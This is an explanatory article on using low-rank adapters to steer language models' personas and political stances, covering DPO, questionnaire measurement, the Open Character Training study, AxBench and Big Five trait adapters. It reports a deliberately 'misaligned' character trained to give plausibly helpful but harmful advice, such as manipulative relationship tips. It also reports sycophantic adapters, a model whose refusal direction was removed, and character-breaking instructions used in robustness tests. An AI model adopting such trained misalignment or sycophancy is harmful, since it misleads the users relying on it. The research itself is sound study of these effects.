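# Low-rank adapters as a way to steer language models, and their limits on complex topics

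## What a low-rank adapter is and how its effect is measured

A low-rank adapter (LoRA, from "low-rank adaptation") is a small set of extra weights that developers train on top of a finished language model while the model's own weights stay frozen. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced the method at Microsoft in *LoRA* (2021) to save memory and disk space, because retraining a large model for every new task had become too expensive. Developers now also use adapters for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour in a chosen direction. For example, an adapter can change the character a model presents or the side it takes in a political dispute.

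It is much less clear how consistent such a change is across topics, what else changes with it, and what happens to it on questions with more than two sides. Most of the experiments use small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Their results also depend a good deal on how the experimenters measured the shift, so the methods of measurement need about as much explanation as the adapter.

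### The arithmetic of an adapter

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, which the model's layers transform repeatedly. Much of this computation is matrix multiplication. For example, a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns multiplies a vector x of 4,096 numbers to produce another vector of the same length, h = Wx. Each number in h is a weighted sum of all the numbers in x, and the entries of W are the weights.

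Full fine-tuning lets further training alter every one of those entries. Hu and colleagues started from a hunch that the alteration a model needs for a new task is far simpler than the matrix it alters. They froze W and wrote the alteration as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The product BA has the same shape as W and is added to it entry by entry. The developer chooses the rank r, which is usually much smaller than d and k.

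*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study from the AI company Thinking Machines, writes BA as a sum of r pieces, where r is the rank and each piece is the product of one column of B and one row of A. The row of A measures how far the incoming vector points in one direction. The adapter adds the matching column of B, a fixed direction, to the output in that proportion. A rank-1 adapter can therefore change the output of a given matrix only along a single line, whatever the input, while a rank-16 adapter can combine sixteen such directions. A real adapter has a separate A and B for each of many matrices, with non-linear steps in between, so even a rank-1 adapter is not limited to one behaviour. How much rank matters for steering has to be tested by experiment.

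The scaling factor α is a constant that the developer sets before training. Hu and colleagues set it to the first r they tried and kept it there. Thinking Machines used 32, so at rank 16 the product BA is multiplied by 2. Dividing α by r keeps the early training updates about the same size at every rank, so the developer doesn't have to retune the learning rate when the rank changes. Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA starts at zero and the model with the adapter initially behaves exactly like the model without it.

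The full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, B and A have 65,536 entries each, so only 131,072 numbers are trained, or 0.78% of the original count. Doubling the rank doubles the number trained. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two kinds of attention matrix in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. Attention is the part of the network through which each token draws on the others. The file they had to store shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and the memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

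In Hu and colleagues' 2021 tests, an adapter with 4.7 million trained weights did about as well as full fine-tuning. It scored 73.4% against 73.8% at turning questions into database queries, and 91.7% against 89.5% at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Neither task involves opinion or character, so these results show that the method trains well but not whether it can steer a model. Practice has since changed. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, but Thinking Machines got better results from adapting the layers that process each token separately, even with about the same number of trained weights.

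Because BA is simply added to the model's weights, developers can easily swap or scale an adapter. To swap it, they subtract BA and add another pair's product. Hu and colleagues estimate that storing a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 this way takes about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. To scale an adapter, developers multiply BA by a number such as a half, two or minus one. Because the network as a whole is not linear, halving the weight change does not necessarily halve the change in behaviour.

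Merging can mean computing W' once and storing it in place of W, or combining several adapters. A model merged in the first way runs exactly as fast as the original, but a server can no longer easily answer requests for different adapters in one batch. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) treats adapters as plug-ins and devotes a branch of the survey to methods for mixing them.

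Developers can also steer a model without an adapter. A system prompt is text that the developer places ahead of the conversation. It changes no weights and has an effect only while the text is there. Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the model's internal activations while it runs, also without changing the weights. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, so the developer has to store a complete second model.

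### Two kinds of training example

The training data and the training objective determine what the adapter learns, within the form set by the formula. Two objectives recur in the steering experiments, and an invented question, "Should the city cap rents?", illustrates how they differ.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. A training example pairs the question with a target answer, such as "Yes. A cap keeps tenants in their homes while the city builds more." Training raises the probability of each token in that answer, given the question and the tokens before it. The example does not mark any other answer as wrong.

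Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs. The example now holds the question, the same "Yes" answer marked as preferred, and a rejected one: "No. A cap discourages building, and tenants pay for that later." Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised the method to replace a more cumbersome procedure, in which developers first trained a separate model to predict human preferences and then used reinforcement learning against its scores. For a question x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the quantity that training drives down is

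$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here π_θ is the probability under the model being trained, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference copy, normally the model after SFT. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. Each update pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, giving the most weight to pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

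Because the formula contains only the gap between the two answers, the loss can fall even when the model becomes less likely to give the answer it was supposed to learn. Suppose β is 0.1. Before training, both log ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training then lowers the log probability of the intended answer, "Yes", by 1 and that of "No" by 5, the loss falls to 0.51. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this effect likelihood displacement and produced severe cases of it by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. The effect is often harmless, but the lost probability shifts to other answers, and in a political adapter it could go to a third answer outside the pair.

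### What steering changes

Experimenters steer models to change either their persona or their stance, and the two are easily confused. A persona is the character a model presents, including its tone, traits and apparent values. A stance is the side it takes on a stated question. A model can argue for rent caps warmly or gruffly, and a gruff persona need not include any view on them.

A contested topic is a question on which informed people disagree, often because their values differ. D'Avenia and Basile (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, count political opinion among the subjects that have no single objective truth to check an answer against. A complex topic is one where "agree" or "disagree" is not an adequate answer, because the question has several dimensions or depends on facts and reasoning. "Should the city cap rents?"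 is contested, but it can be answered yes or no. "What should the city do about housing costs?" is complex, because a decent answer has to deal with building rules, subsidies, taxes and the evidence on each. Training a model on a thousand pairs about rent caps gives it a stance on rent caps, but it is not obvious what that training does to its answers to the broader question.

### Questionnaires, essays and votes

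The most common measure is a multiple-choice questionnaire, which in political work is nearly always the Political Compass Test. The test has been online since 2001 and consists of 62 statements, such as "All authority should be questioned", each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. The answers add up to two scores between −10 and +10, one running from economic left to economic right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

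The scoring rule is not public. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked it out by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website and fitting weights to the resulting scores. They found that 18 statements count towards the economic score, 43 towards the social score and one towards neither. The economic statements are fewer but weigh more on average. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the score by an average of 1.11 points for an economic statement and 0.47 for a social one.

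A model can therefore get a political score that reflects only the order of the answer options. One that always picked the first option in the usual order, "strongly disagree", would score 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, a marked authoritarian lean. Debevc and colleagues cancel this effect by averaging over reversed orderings, but a model that chooses by position alone then scores at the origin and looks centrist. The smallest model they tested, Gemma 3 1B, did score near the centre, and its answers to individual items pointed in the expected direction exactly half the time, which is chance level.

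A model's habit of favouring certain words can also skew its questionnaire answers. People who fill in surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, and *Framing the Narrative* (2026) lists this acquiescence among the known hazards of multiple choice for language models. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) instead found that models tended to answer "no", even where "no" meant agreeing. Questionnaires are still cheap to run and allow comparison across models. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that fixed choices leave out open-ended reasoning, but defends the Political Compass Test because models lean the same way across many different questionnaires. That consistency is reasonable evidence for the direction of a model's lean, but weaker evidence for its size or for the model's position on any single topic.

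A second approach, closer to ordinary use, lets the model write freely and has another language model (an LLM judge) score the text. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that models gave substantively different answers to the Political Compass Test when they weren't forced to choose an option, and different answers again in a realistic open setting. Rewording the statements also changed the answers.

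The judge also introduces errors. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Mistral 7B had the highest bias score on ambiguous questions when it chose among options (+16.4%) and the lowest when it wrote freely (+1.4%). Some of that drop may be real, but the judge sometimes labeled answers "unknown" too readily, which lowers the measured bias regardless of what the model wrote.

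In the remaining approach, the experimenter offers the model two options, records which one it chooses, and repeats this over many pairs. The Bradley-Terry model, which DPO also relies on, is a standard way to turn these choices into scores. It assumes that the chance of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between their scores, so a difference of 1 means a 73% chance of choosing the higher-scoring option. Experimenters hope that choices reveal preferences that a model's general statements do not.

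*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) partly tests revealed preference in Swiss politics. Barmettler gave 66 models a 75-question policy questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss National Council. He also had models vote on real referendum proposals. The left lean reported in earlier questionnaire studies did not carry over to these votes, where models agreed most with two centrist parties, Die Mitte and the FDP. Two models voted no on 83 to 94% of the proposals, both progressive and conservative. Barmettler interprets this as aversion to change, but a tendency to answer "no" regardless of content would produce the same pattern. The test is only partial because a referendum vote with no consequences is still a stated answer.

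### How irrelevant text moves the score

These methods disagree partly because each puts different words around the same proposition, and even irrelevant words can change the answer. To measure this effect, D'Avenia and Basile put the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article before each Political Compass statement and asked for an opinion in free text. Six of the articles described everyday objects such as a table or a sink, six described kinds of music, and six described American presidents. The articles on presidents were included for comparison, because their content ought to affect the answers.

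The model received each of the 62 statements in 10 phrasings, and each phrasing was paired in turn with 4 extra instructions meant to stop it from giving neutral answers. That makes 62 × 4 × 10 = 2,480 answers, or 40 complete test scores, for each model and each added paragraph. A small Mistral model sorted the answers into the test's four options. Its labels matched a human reader's on 91% of a sample of 200 answers, or 95.5% when the "strongly" answers were counted together with the milder ones.

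The main results come from an altered Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The ordinary version took no clear stance in about 35% of its answers, so D'Avenia and Basile used an "abliterated" copy, from which someone had removed the internal direction that produces refusals. That cut the figure to about 5%. Average shifts against the same prompts without the added paragraph, for a selection of the eighteen texts, were as follows (an asterisk marks those that stayed significant after correction for multiple tests):

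| Paragraph about | Economic shift (+ is right) | Social shift (+ is authoritarian) |
|---|---|---|
| Table | +1.19* | +0.33 |
| Cup | +1.02* | +0.40 |
| Sink | +0.68 | +0.97* |
| Classical music | +1.01* | +0.79* |
| Gospel music | +0.58 | +1.46* |
| Jazz | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| Donald Trump | +5.25* | +3.01* |
| George W. Bush | +2.39* | +1.89* |
| Barack Obama | −1.58* | −0.57* |
| Bill Clinton | −0.07 | +0.11 |

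A description of a table moved Llama's score by about 1 point, which is not negligible on this scale. In 2016, the test's website placed Trump and Hillary Clinton about 1 point apart on the economic axis and about 4 points apart on the social axis.

Why it did so is unclear. With a president in the prompt, the model often answered as that president, and with heavy metal it sometimes wrote as a fan. It occasionally answered as a sink. But phrases like "As a ..." appeared in 54 to 65% of answers after the object paragraphs, compared with about 60% with no added text, so role-play does not seem to be the main cause for the objects.

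The effect also differs between models. On the ordinary Mistral 7B, none of the objects shifted the economic score significantly, but reggae and hip-hop moved it more than a point to the left, whereas they had barely changed Llama's score. Both models are small, and only one paragraph described each object, so a different description of a table might have had no effect. The abliterated Llama is also an imperfect substitute for the ordinary version. When the ordinary version took a stance, the two gave the same one of the four answers 68% of the time.

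D'Avenia and Basile did not run a multiple-choice version for comparison. Debevc and colleagues compared formats, but on only 12 exactly matching prompts per model. Letting a model write an answer before picking an option moved its scores 0.65 points to the left and 0.72 points in the libertarian direction, but the error margins included zero. With a reasoning mode switched on, the gaps were 1.91 and 1.54 points.

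Deliberate steering can have a much larger effect than any of these. In the same study, a prompt describing a free-market persona moved Gemma 3 12B from −2.73 to +6.94 on the economic axis. If an adapter moves a model that far, wording is unlikely to be the cause. A one-point shift is about the same effect as that of a paragraph about a table, so it means little unless the experimenters put the same questions, in several wordings, to the model with and without the adapter.

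## Eleven characters trained into three small models

Companies deliberately give their chatbots a character but publish little about how they do it. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released what they describe as the first open version of the procedure, with its code, training data and adapters. They trained eleven characters into each of three small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, and compared the results with the same characters produced by system prompts and by activation steering.

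Eight of the characters are mostly ways of talking: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The other three directly concern values. The "flourishing" character is candid and puts the good of humanity first, the loving one is gentle with everybody, and the misaligned one gives harmful advice while appearing helpful. The models' makers had already trained all three as assistants, so each adapter had to displace an existing character.

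### From a list of sentences to an adapter

The procedure starts with a constitution, a hand-written list of about ten first-person statements. One line of the sarcastic constitution commits the model to frequent dry humor and deadpan delivery. Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models consisted of instructions for comparing two answers, but Maiya and colleagues wanted sentences that a model could act out directly. They revised the wording after testing early versions.

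For each statement, the researchers wrote five user prompts and had a larger Llama model write 45 more, for a total of about 500 prompts per character. They also added LIMA, an existing general-purpose training set. Some of the character prompts cover serious policy topics. The sarcastic set includes a request for opening remarks at a panel on universal basic income, and the misaligned set includes a request for an analysis of policies against income inequality.

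A stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air, then played the character as a teacher. Its system prompt contained the constitution and instructions to express the character's traits without ever mentioning them. Maiya and colleagues also wrote the opening words of the teacher's private reasoning, so that it began each answer by considering how to stay in character. The small model answered the same prompts with no such instructions. In each DPO pair, the teacher's answer was preferred and the small model's was rejected. The training data excluded the system prompt and the reasoning, so the small model had to learn to behave this way without them.

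The adapters had rank 64 and an α of 128, so BA was multiplied by 2. Each character was trained on about 6 million tokens of text. Maiya and colleagues added two terms to the DPO loss. The first penalizes drift from the original model at every token. The second, which works against likelihood displacement, is the SFT loss on the teacher's answer, with a weight of 0.1.

In the second stage, called introspection, the model wrote its own training data. With the constitution back in the system prompt, it responded a thousand times to each of ten requests for self-description, such as a diary entry or a Wikipedia-style biography. A nonchalant Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The model also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Two sarcastic copies, for example, discussed watching paint dry in great detail. In half of the conversations,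 both copies were free to do whatever they wanted, and in the other half they were invited to reflect on themselves.

Maiya and colleagues used these 12,000 transcripts, about 8 million tokens, for one pass of SFT, again with a rank-64 adapter, and then merged the adapters from the two stages. They hoped that a model describing itself at length would fill in details that a ten-line constitution leaves out. They drew partly on earlier work that changed models' apparent beliefs by training on synthetic documents. They did not vary the amount or source of the introspective data, so we can only guess why it helps. Other researchers have since modified the pipeline to build adapters for the Big Five personality traits.

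### Which traits the models choose

A model's description of its own personality agrees only weakly with how people perceive it, so Maiya and colleagues measured the change with a revealed-preference test instead. The test draws two traits at random from a list of 144 single words, such as "pedantic", "supportive" and "stoic". The system prompt tells the model to choose one and act on it for the whole conversation without revealing its choice. The model then answers a message from a collection of real chats, and GLM 4.5 Air, acting as an LLM judge, decides which trait the model chose.

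Maiya and colleagues collected 25,000 judged answers, which gives each trait about 350 contests, although any two traits are compared directly only two or three times. They converted the results into Elo scores, the scale used for chess players. Elo follows the same logic as the Bradley-Terry model but uses different units. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points means 91%.

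Before training, the three models favored different traits. Qwen leaned towards "methodical" and "formal", Llama more often chose "colloquial", and Gemma's highest-scoring trait under one wording of the prompt was "anxious". Training with the loving constitution spread the scores out, so each model favored some traits and avoided others more strongly. It also made the models' rankings more alike, raising the average Spearman correlation between them from 0.44 to 0.87.

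Spearman's measure compares two orderings of the same n items. If d is the gap between an item's position in one list and its position in the other, then (ignoring ties)

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Identical rankings have a correlation of 1, and unrelated rankings have a correlation of about 0. With 144 traits, a correlation of 0.44 corresponds to a root-mean-square gap of about 44 places between a trait's positions in the two rankings, and 0.87 corresponds to about 21 places. The rankings became much more similar, but they still differ noticeably.

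The test also separates characters that look similar. The flourishing and loving constitutions both suppressed traits such as arrogance, but the flourishing one moved the model more toward ethics and away from sycophancy, while the loving one made it more contemplative and gentle. The constitutions describe only what the model should do, yet the opposite traits also weakened. Maiya and colleagues conclude that the model learns the spirit of the constitution as well as its letter.

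Some of the convergence probably arose because all three models learned from the same teacher, which was also the judge. The test also can't distinguish a preference from a lost ability. If an adapter makes every answer gentle, the judge will report that the model picked "gentle" over "blunt" even when the model tried to be blunt. Nearly all of the 144 words describe a manner of speaking. The list includes "progressive" and "conservative," but nothing on it would show which side a model takes on rent caps.

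### Staying in character

A system prompt can also make a model sarcastic without any training, so an adapter is worth the extra work only if it does something a prompt can't. To look for such an advantage, Maiya and colleagues first tested how well the characters withstood attempts to break them. They took 500 new prompts and appended one of eight instructions to each, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." A small classifier, trained on ordinary in-character answers from all the methods, then predicted which of the eleven characters had produced each reply. They scored the classifier by F1, which combines the share of its predictions that were right with the share of each character's answers it identified. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing among eleven equally common characters would score about 0.09.

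Prompted characters were especially brittle and often reverted to the generic helpful assistant. Activation steering did much better on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. The trained adapters scored highest on average across the models, and the version with both training stages beat the version with DPO alone.

However, some of the eight instructions are simply requests about style. One asks for "a neutral, natural tone and style", and a user who asks for that and gets more sarcasm has reason to complain. A developer may want the model to stay in character even then, but the test rewards a model for disregarding what the user asked.

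A gentler test avoids the problem. The original model answers the first question in its usual voice, the user says "Tell me more", and the trained model writes the follow-up. The earlier answer makes the trained model more likely to continue as the standard assistant. On this test, Maiya and colleagues compared only the two stages of their own training. To measure coherence, they had GLM 4.5 Air choose the more coherent of two answers to the same prompt, and they kept only the verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order. The win rates have standard errors of 2 to 7 points.

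| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up in character, DPO stage only (F1) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Follow-up in character, both stages (F1) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Full training judged more coherent than a system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Full training judged more coherent than activation steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| Full training judged more coherent than the DPO stage only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

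The second stage clearly helped, most of all on Qwen. In the essay *Opening the black box of character training*, Lambert (2025), one of the study's four authors, describes Qwen's built-in personality as more rigid than Llama's or Gemma's and harder to edit out.

On Gemma, the adapter's advantage in coherence over a system prompt is about one standard error. Maiya and colleagues attribute this to Gemma playing its prompted characters with less exaggeration. Training had also pulled the adapters towards the judge's own writing style, so the judge could have favored them. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models to evaluate models may introduce bias and circularity, and suggest human raters as a remedy.

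Steering did worse than training partly because its strength is hard to set. The steering vector came from the difference in activations between in-character and ordinary answers to "please talk about anything". Maiya and colleagues tuned its multiplier by hand to 0.7 for Llama, 4 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma. When a user suggested that vaccines are mostly a way for doctors to make money, the steered sarcastic Llama switched to capital letters and produced one very long hyphenated word. The trained version stayed readable and replied that doctors generally get paid whether or not people vaccinate themselves.

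How well a character survives also depends on the character. *Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous preprint, paired three of the released Qwen adapters with system prompts for the same three characters, in every combination, and scored the answers against each constitution. On the loving constitution, the adapter explained 95% of the variation in scores. On the misaligned one, it explained only 43% and the prompt explained the rest, and a loving prompt undid most of the misaligned adapter's effect. The likely reason is that Qwen's original training as a harmless assistant supports the loving character and works against the misaligned one.

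### General ability

Maiya and colleagues tested the flourishing, loving and misaligned versions on five standard benchmarks. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the original Llama scored 67.4%, the flourishing version 64.1%, the loving version 65.3% and the misaligned version 53.9%. The error margins for the first three were more than 3 points. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the original scored 59.2% and the misaligned version 41.9%. They did not run these tests on prompted or steered models, but they cite earlier studies in which stronger steering reduced general ability.

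On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Qwen dropped from 54.7% to 47.9% with the adapter for the flourishing character, which is supposed to tell hard truths, and to 47.4% with the loving one. The error margins are only about 1 point, yet the paper describes the misaligned character's losses as the only notable ones. Llama and Gemma showed no comparable drop on TruthfulQA with these two characters. Qwen also gained more than 10 points on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

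The misaligned character's lower scores may be deliberate. Its constitution calls for advice that seems plausible but misleads, and many of the teacher's answers in its training data were subtly wrong. But wrong exam answers are a change in what the model says, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that character training mainly changes how it speaks.

### The steroid question

Maiya and colleagues describe character training as changing "manner over content". They illustrate this with the question "Where can I buy steroids?" The original Llama replies that it can't help. The sarcastic version supposes that the user plans to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger and mentions that there are plenty of legal supplements. The caring version gently suggests healthier approaches. The casual one isn't comfortable helping with "that kind of thing" and recommends a doctor, the protective one mentions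 legitimate medical uses, and the poetic one talks about rivers carving stone. Lambert reads the example the same way in his 2026 lecture, *An Introduction to Character Training*, noting that every answer is still a refusal.

This follows from how DPO works. When one refusal is in character and the other is not, they differ mainly in voice, and such a pair doesn't reward the model for naming a supplier. The trained model still refuses because the original model and the teacher both refuse.

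On a contested topic, the teacher and the small model may well disagree. Suppose the question is whether the city should cap rents. The sarcastic constitution doesn't specify whether to mock landlords or the people who want caps, so the teacher's answer will depend on whatever lean the teacher already has. If the small model's answer was balanced, the pair differs in stance as well as voice, and DPO trains the small model on both differences. Training could give a character adapter a political lean this way without anyone intending it. Maiya and colleagues did not measure stances, so the steroid example gives no evidence about how often this happens.

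The flourishing constitution addresses such questions directly in a line that commits the model to avoiding "middle" views, on the grounds that playing both sides is itself a view of the world. This favors taking a side but doesn't specify which, so the choice again depends on the teacher.

The substance changed in several of Maiya and colleagues' sample answers. When a user claimed that all music made after the 20th century is objectively bad and wanted help with an essay on it, the original Llama offered an outline and five counterpoints. The sycophantic version praised the user's perspective and suggested writing about the decline of melodic complexity. To a user who wanted more control in a relationship, the original recommended compromise and respect, while the misaligned version recommended guilt and withholding affection. In each case the constitution contains a rule about content,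 either to agree with the user or to mislead them.

A model's answers can lose content when it takes on a character, even one that is mainly a tone. When a user asked whether to call the police about a neighbor's barking dog, the original Llama gave six suggestions, including checking the local noise rules and keeping a record. The nonchalant version suggested a chat through the fence and concluded that life is too short to stress about barking dogs. Its constitution includes an instruction to downplay urgency, which amounts to taking a position on a question such as climate policy.

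These are single answers, and a second sample from the same model might differ. *Side Effects of Character Training* provides broader evidence. The Qwen adapters answered moral dilemmas, and then models from the same group and three large commercial models judged which of two answers better fit a given constitution. Most adapters worked as intended. On average, an adapter gained 156 Elo points over the original Qwen on its own constitution. But the sarcastic adapter gained 140 points on the misaligned constitution, while the misaligned adapter gained 115. On the flourishing constitution, the adapter trained for it gained only 15 points, and all the others scored below the original model.

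Putting the sarcastic constitution in a system prompt did not have this effect. The judges saw prompted sarcasm as an obvious performance but found some of the trained model's answers quietly harmful. This suggests that the adapter changed more than tone, although the test covers only one base model and one set of dilemmas. The judges also included the misaligned model, whose verdicts on misalignment may be unreliable. The results fit Lambert's essay fairly well. In his experience, it is easy to imprint a character but hard to make the data match the intention, because data written for one personality can go wrong in unexpected ways.

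Developers can also use character training to change how models make decisions. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that this training made models substantially more cautious in choices with money at stake. In the Gemma models, the caution carried over strongly to choices about computing time, but more weakly to choices about lives saved or another user's money. All the models could easily follow the constitution when it was in the prompt, but Gemma and Qwen differed clearly in how quickly and how strongly training instilled it. A model that can play a character on request may therefore still be hard to train to adopt that character.

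### A benchmark that prompting won

In his lecture, Lambert lists prompting, activation steering and training in order of increasing effect. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison from Stanford, ranked prompting highest instead. It tested methods of making a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. The tests covered 500 concepts and used the 2-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight versions of Gemma 2.

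For each concept the model answered ten everyday instructions. An LLM judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

Scores of 1, 2 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, as when a model talks about the bridge but ignores the question. The table gives the main results, averaged over the two layers that Wu and colleagues tested in each model.

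| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another language model | 0.715 | 1.074 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained low-rank edit of activations) | 0.712 | 0.771 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | not tested | 0.676 |
| Low-rank adapter | 0.639 | 0.591 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained edit along one direction) | 0.571 | 0.516 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean (difference between average activations) | 0.238 | 0.240 | 0.239 |
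| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.164 | 0.166 | 0.165 |

In both studies, adapters beat simple activation steering. DiffMean, the simplest version, uses a vector that is the difference between average activations on text with and without the concept. Its score was well under half the adapter's.

The lowest score in the table, for sparse autoencoders, is less certain. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of labeled features, so that an experimenter can look up a concept and add its feature. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, came close to the adapter's score on AxBench by using supervision to select and label the features. Wu and colleagues had suspected that poor labels were part of the reason for the low score.

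The studies seem to contradict each other on prompts versus adapters because they tested different things. AxBench measures whether a model does what the experimenter wants when nobody interferes, and naming a bridge in a prompt easily gets a bridge into the answer. Maiya and colleagues' adversarial test measures whether the behavior persists when a user tries to stop it. Prompts are vulnerable in that test because the user's instruction competes with them directly.

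The adapters were also trained very differently. Wu and colleagues trained theirs by SFT on only 72 example answers per concept, because they wanted a method that used few resources. Maiya and colleagues used about 14 million tokens per character over two stages, and their DPO pairs showed the model what to stop doing as well as what to do. The steering methods in AxBench also benefited from tuning. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. They ran the adapter at only one strength, although developers can scale an adapter too.

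Maiya and colleagues' adapters also beat prompts on coherence, where no user was attacking, so that result needs another explanation. The choice of model is part of it. The adapters won by large margins on Llama and Qwen but were nearly level with prompts on Gemma, the family that AxBench used. On AxBench's smaller Gemma model, prompting led the low-rank adapter by only 0.08.

Most of prompting's lead came from the larger model, where its score rose by half while the adapter's fell slightly. Larger models may follow prompts better. Maiya and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion weights, so the adapters' advantage in coherence could shrink or disappear in larger models. Their advantage in robustness would not necessarily shrink too, since a model that obeys its system prompt more closely may also obey a user who tells it to stop playing the character.

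## Personality adapters that can be scaled, reversed and added

A character such as "sarcastic" combines several habits, and a developer can't use its adapter to change one habit without changing the others. In *Persona Cartography*, Baines, Koroliuk and colleagues (2026) instead trained adapters for single traits from the Big Five, psychology's standard description of personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A developer could train each adapter once, then turn it up or down, reverse it or combine it with others. *Personality Vector* (2025) had already tried something similar with fine-tuned models, by subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and merging a scaled copy of the difference into another model.

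### Ten adapters and a control

For each of the five traits, Baines and colleagues trained one adapter to raise it (an amplifier) and one to lower it (a suppressor). They trained an eleventh adapter, the control, the same way, but with a constitution instructing the model not to vary on any of the traits. If the training procedure had no effect of its own, the control would leave the model roughly unchanged.

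Baines and colleagues used the two-stage character training of Maiya and colleagues, again at rank 64, but with much plainer constitutions. Each one describes the model as high (or low) in one trait and not varying on the other four. The main change was that the teacher also wrote the rejected answers in the DPO pairs, instead of the small model. They found that this gave a cleaner direction and made amplifiers and suppressors more likely to push in opposite directions.

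They trained adapters for six models from 4 to 32 billion weights, in the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, but ran the full set of tests only on Llama 3.1 8B. An LLM judge, calibrated against a human-validated panel, scored each trait in the model's free text from −4 to +4. A multiple-choice questionnaire called TRAIT measured how the model describes itself. The other five models were tested only on TRAIT and the MMLU exam questions, apart from one experiment on frustration in Gemma. The evidence for larger models is therefore mostly about their self-descriptions.

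### The arithmetic

If ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ are the weight changes of two adapters (each the product BA with its scaling factor), a developer can combine them at strengths s₁ and s₂:

$$W' = W + s_1\,\Delta W_1 + s_2\,\Delta W_2$$

A strength of −1 reverses an adapter. In an invented example with a single matrix, the frozen matrix produces the output (3, 1) for some input. The extraversion amplifier adds (1, 0.2) to this output, and the conscientiousness suppressor adds (0.3, −1). The next step in the network replaces negative numbers with zero, as many networks do in some form.

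| Adapter and strength | Output of the matrix | After the next step |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Extraversion amplifier × 1 | (4, 1.2) | (4, 1.2) |
| Extraversion amplifier × 0.5 | (3.5, 1.1) | (3.5, 1.1) |
| Extraversion amplifier × −1 | (2, 0.8) | (2, 0.8) |
| Conscientiousness suppressor × 1 | (3.3, 0) | (3.3, 0) |
| Conscientiousness suppressor × 2 | (3.6, −1) | (3.6, 0) |
| Conscientiousness suppressor × −1 | (2.7, 2) | (2.7, 2) |
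| Both × 1 | (4.3, 0.2) | (4.3, 0.2) |

The arithmetic is exact in the middle column but sometimes fails in the last. Doubling the suppressor has no further effect on the second number, which has already reached zero, while reversing the suppressor moves that number a full step the other way. A real model has thousands of such numbers in dozens of layers, so developers have to measure the effect of a given strength.

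Adding and reversing adapters are both easy to get wrong. To add two adapters, the developer has to sum the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, not the thin matrices. Summing the matrices first gives (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂), which also contains B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, two terms that neither adapter's training produced. The correct sum of two rank-64 adapters can have a rank of up to 128. To reverse an adapter, the developer changes the sign of either B or A, because changing both gives back the original product.

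### How independently the traits move

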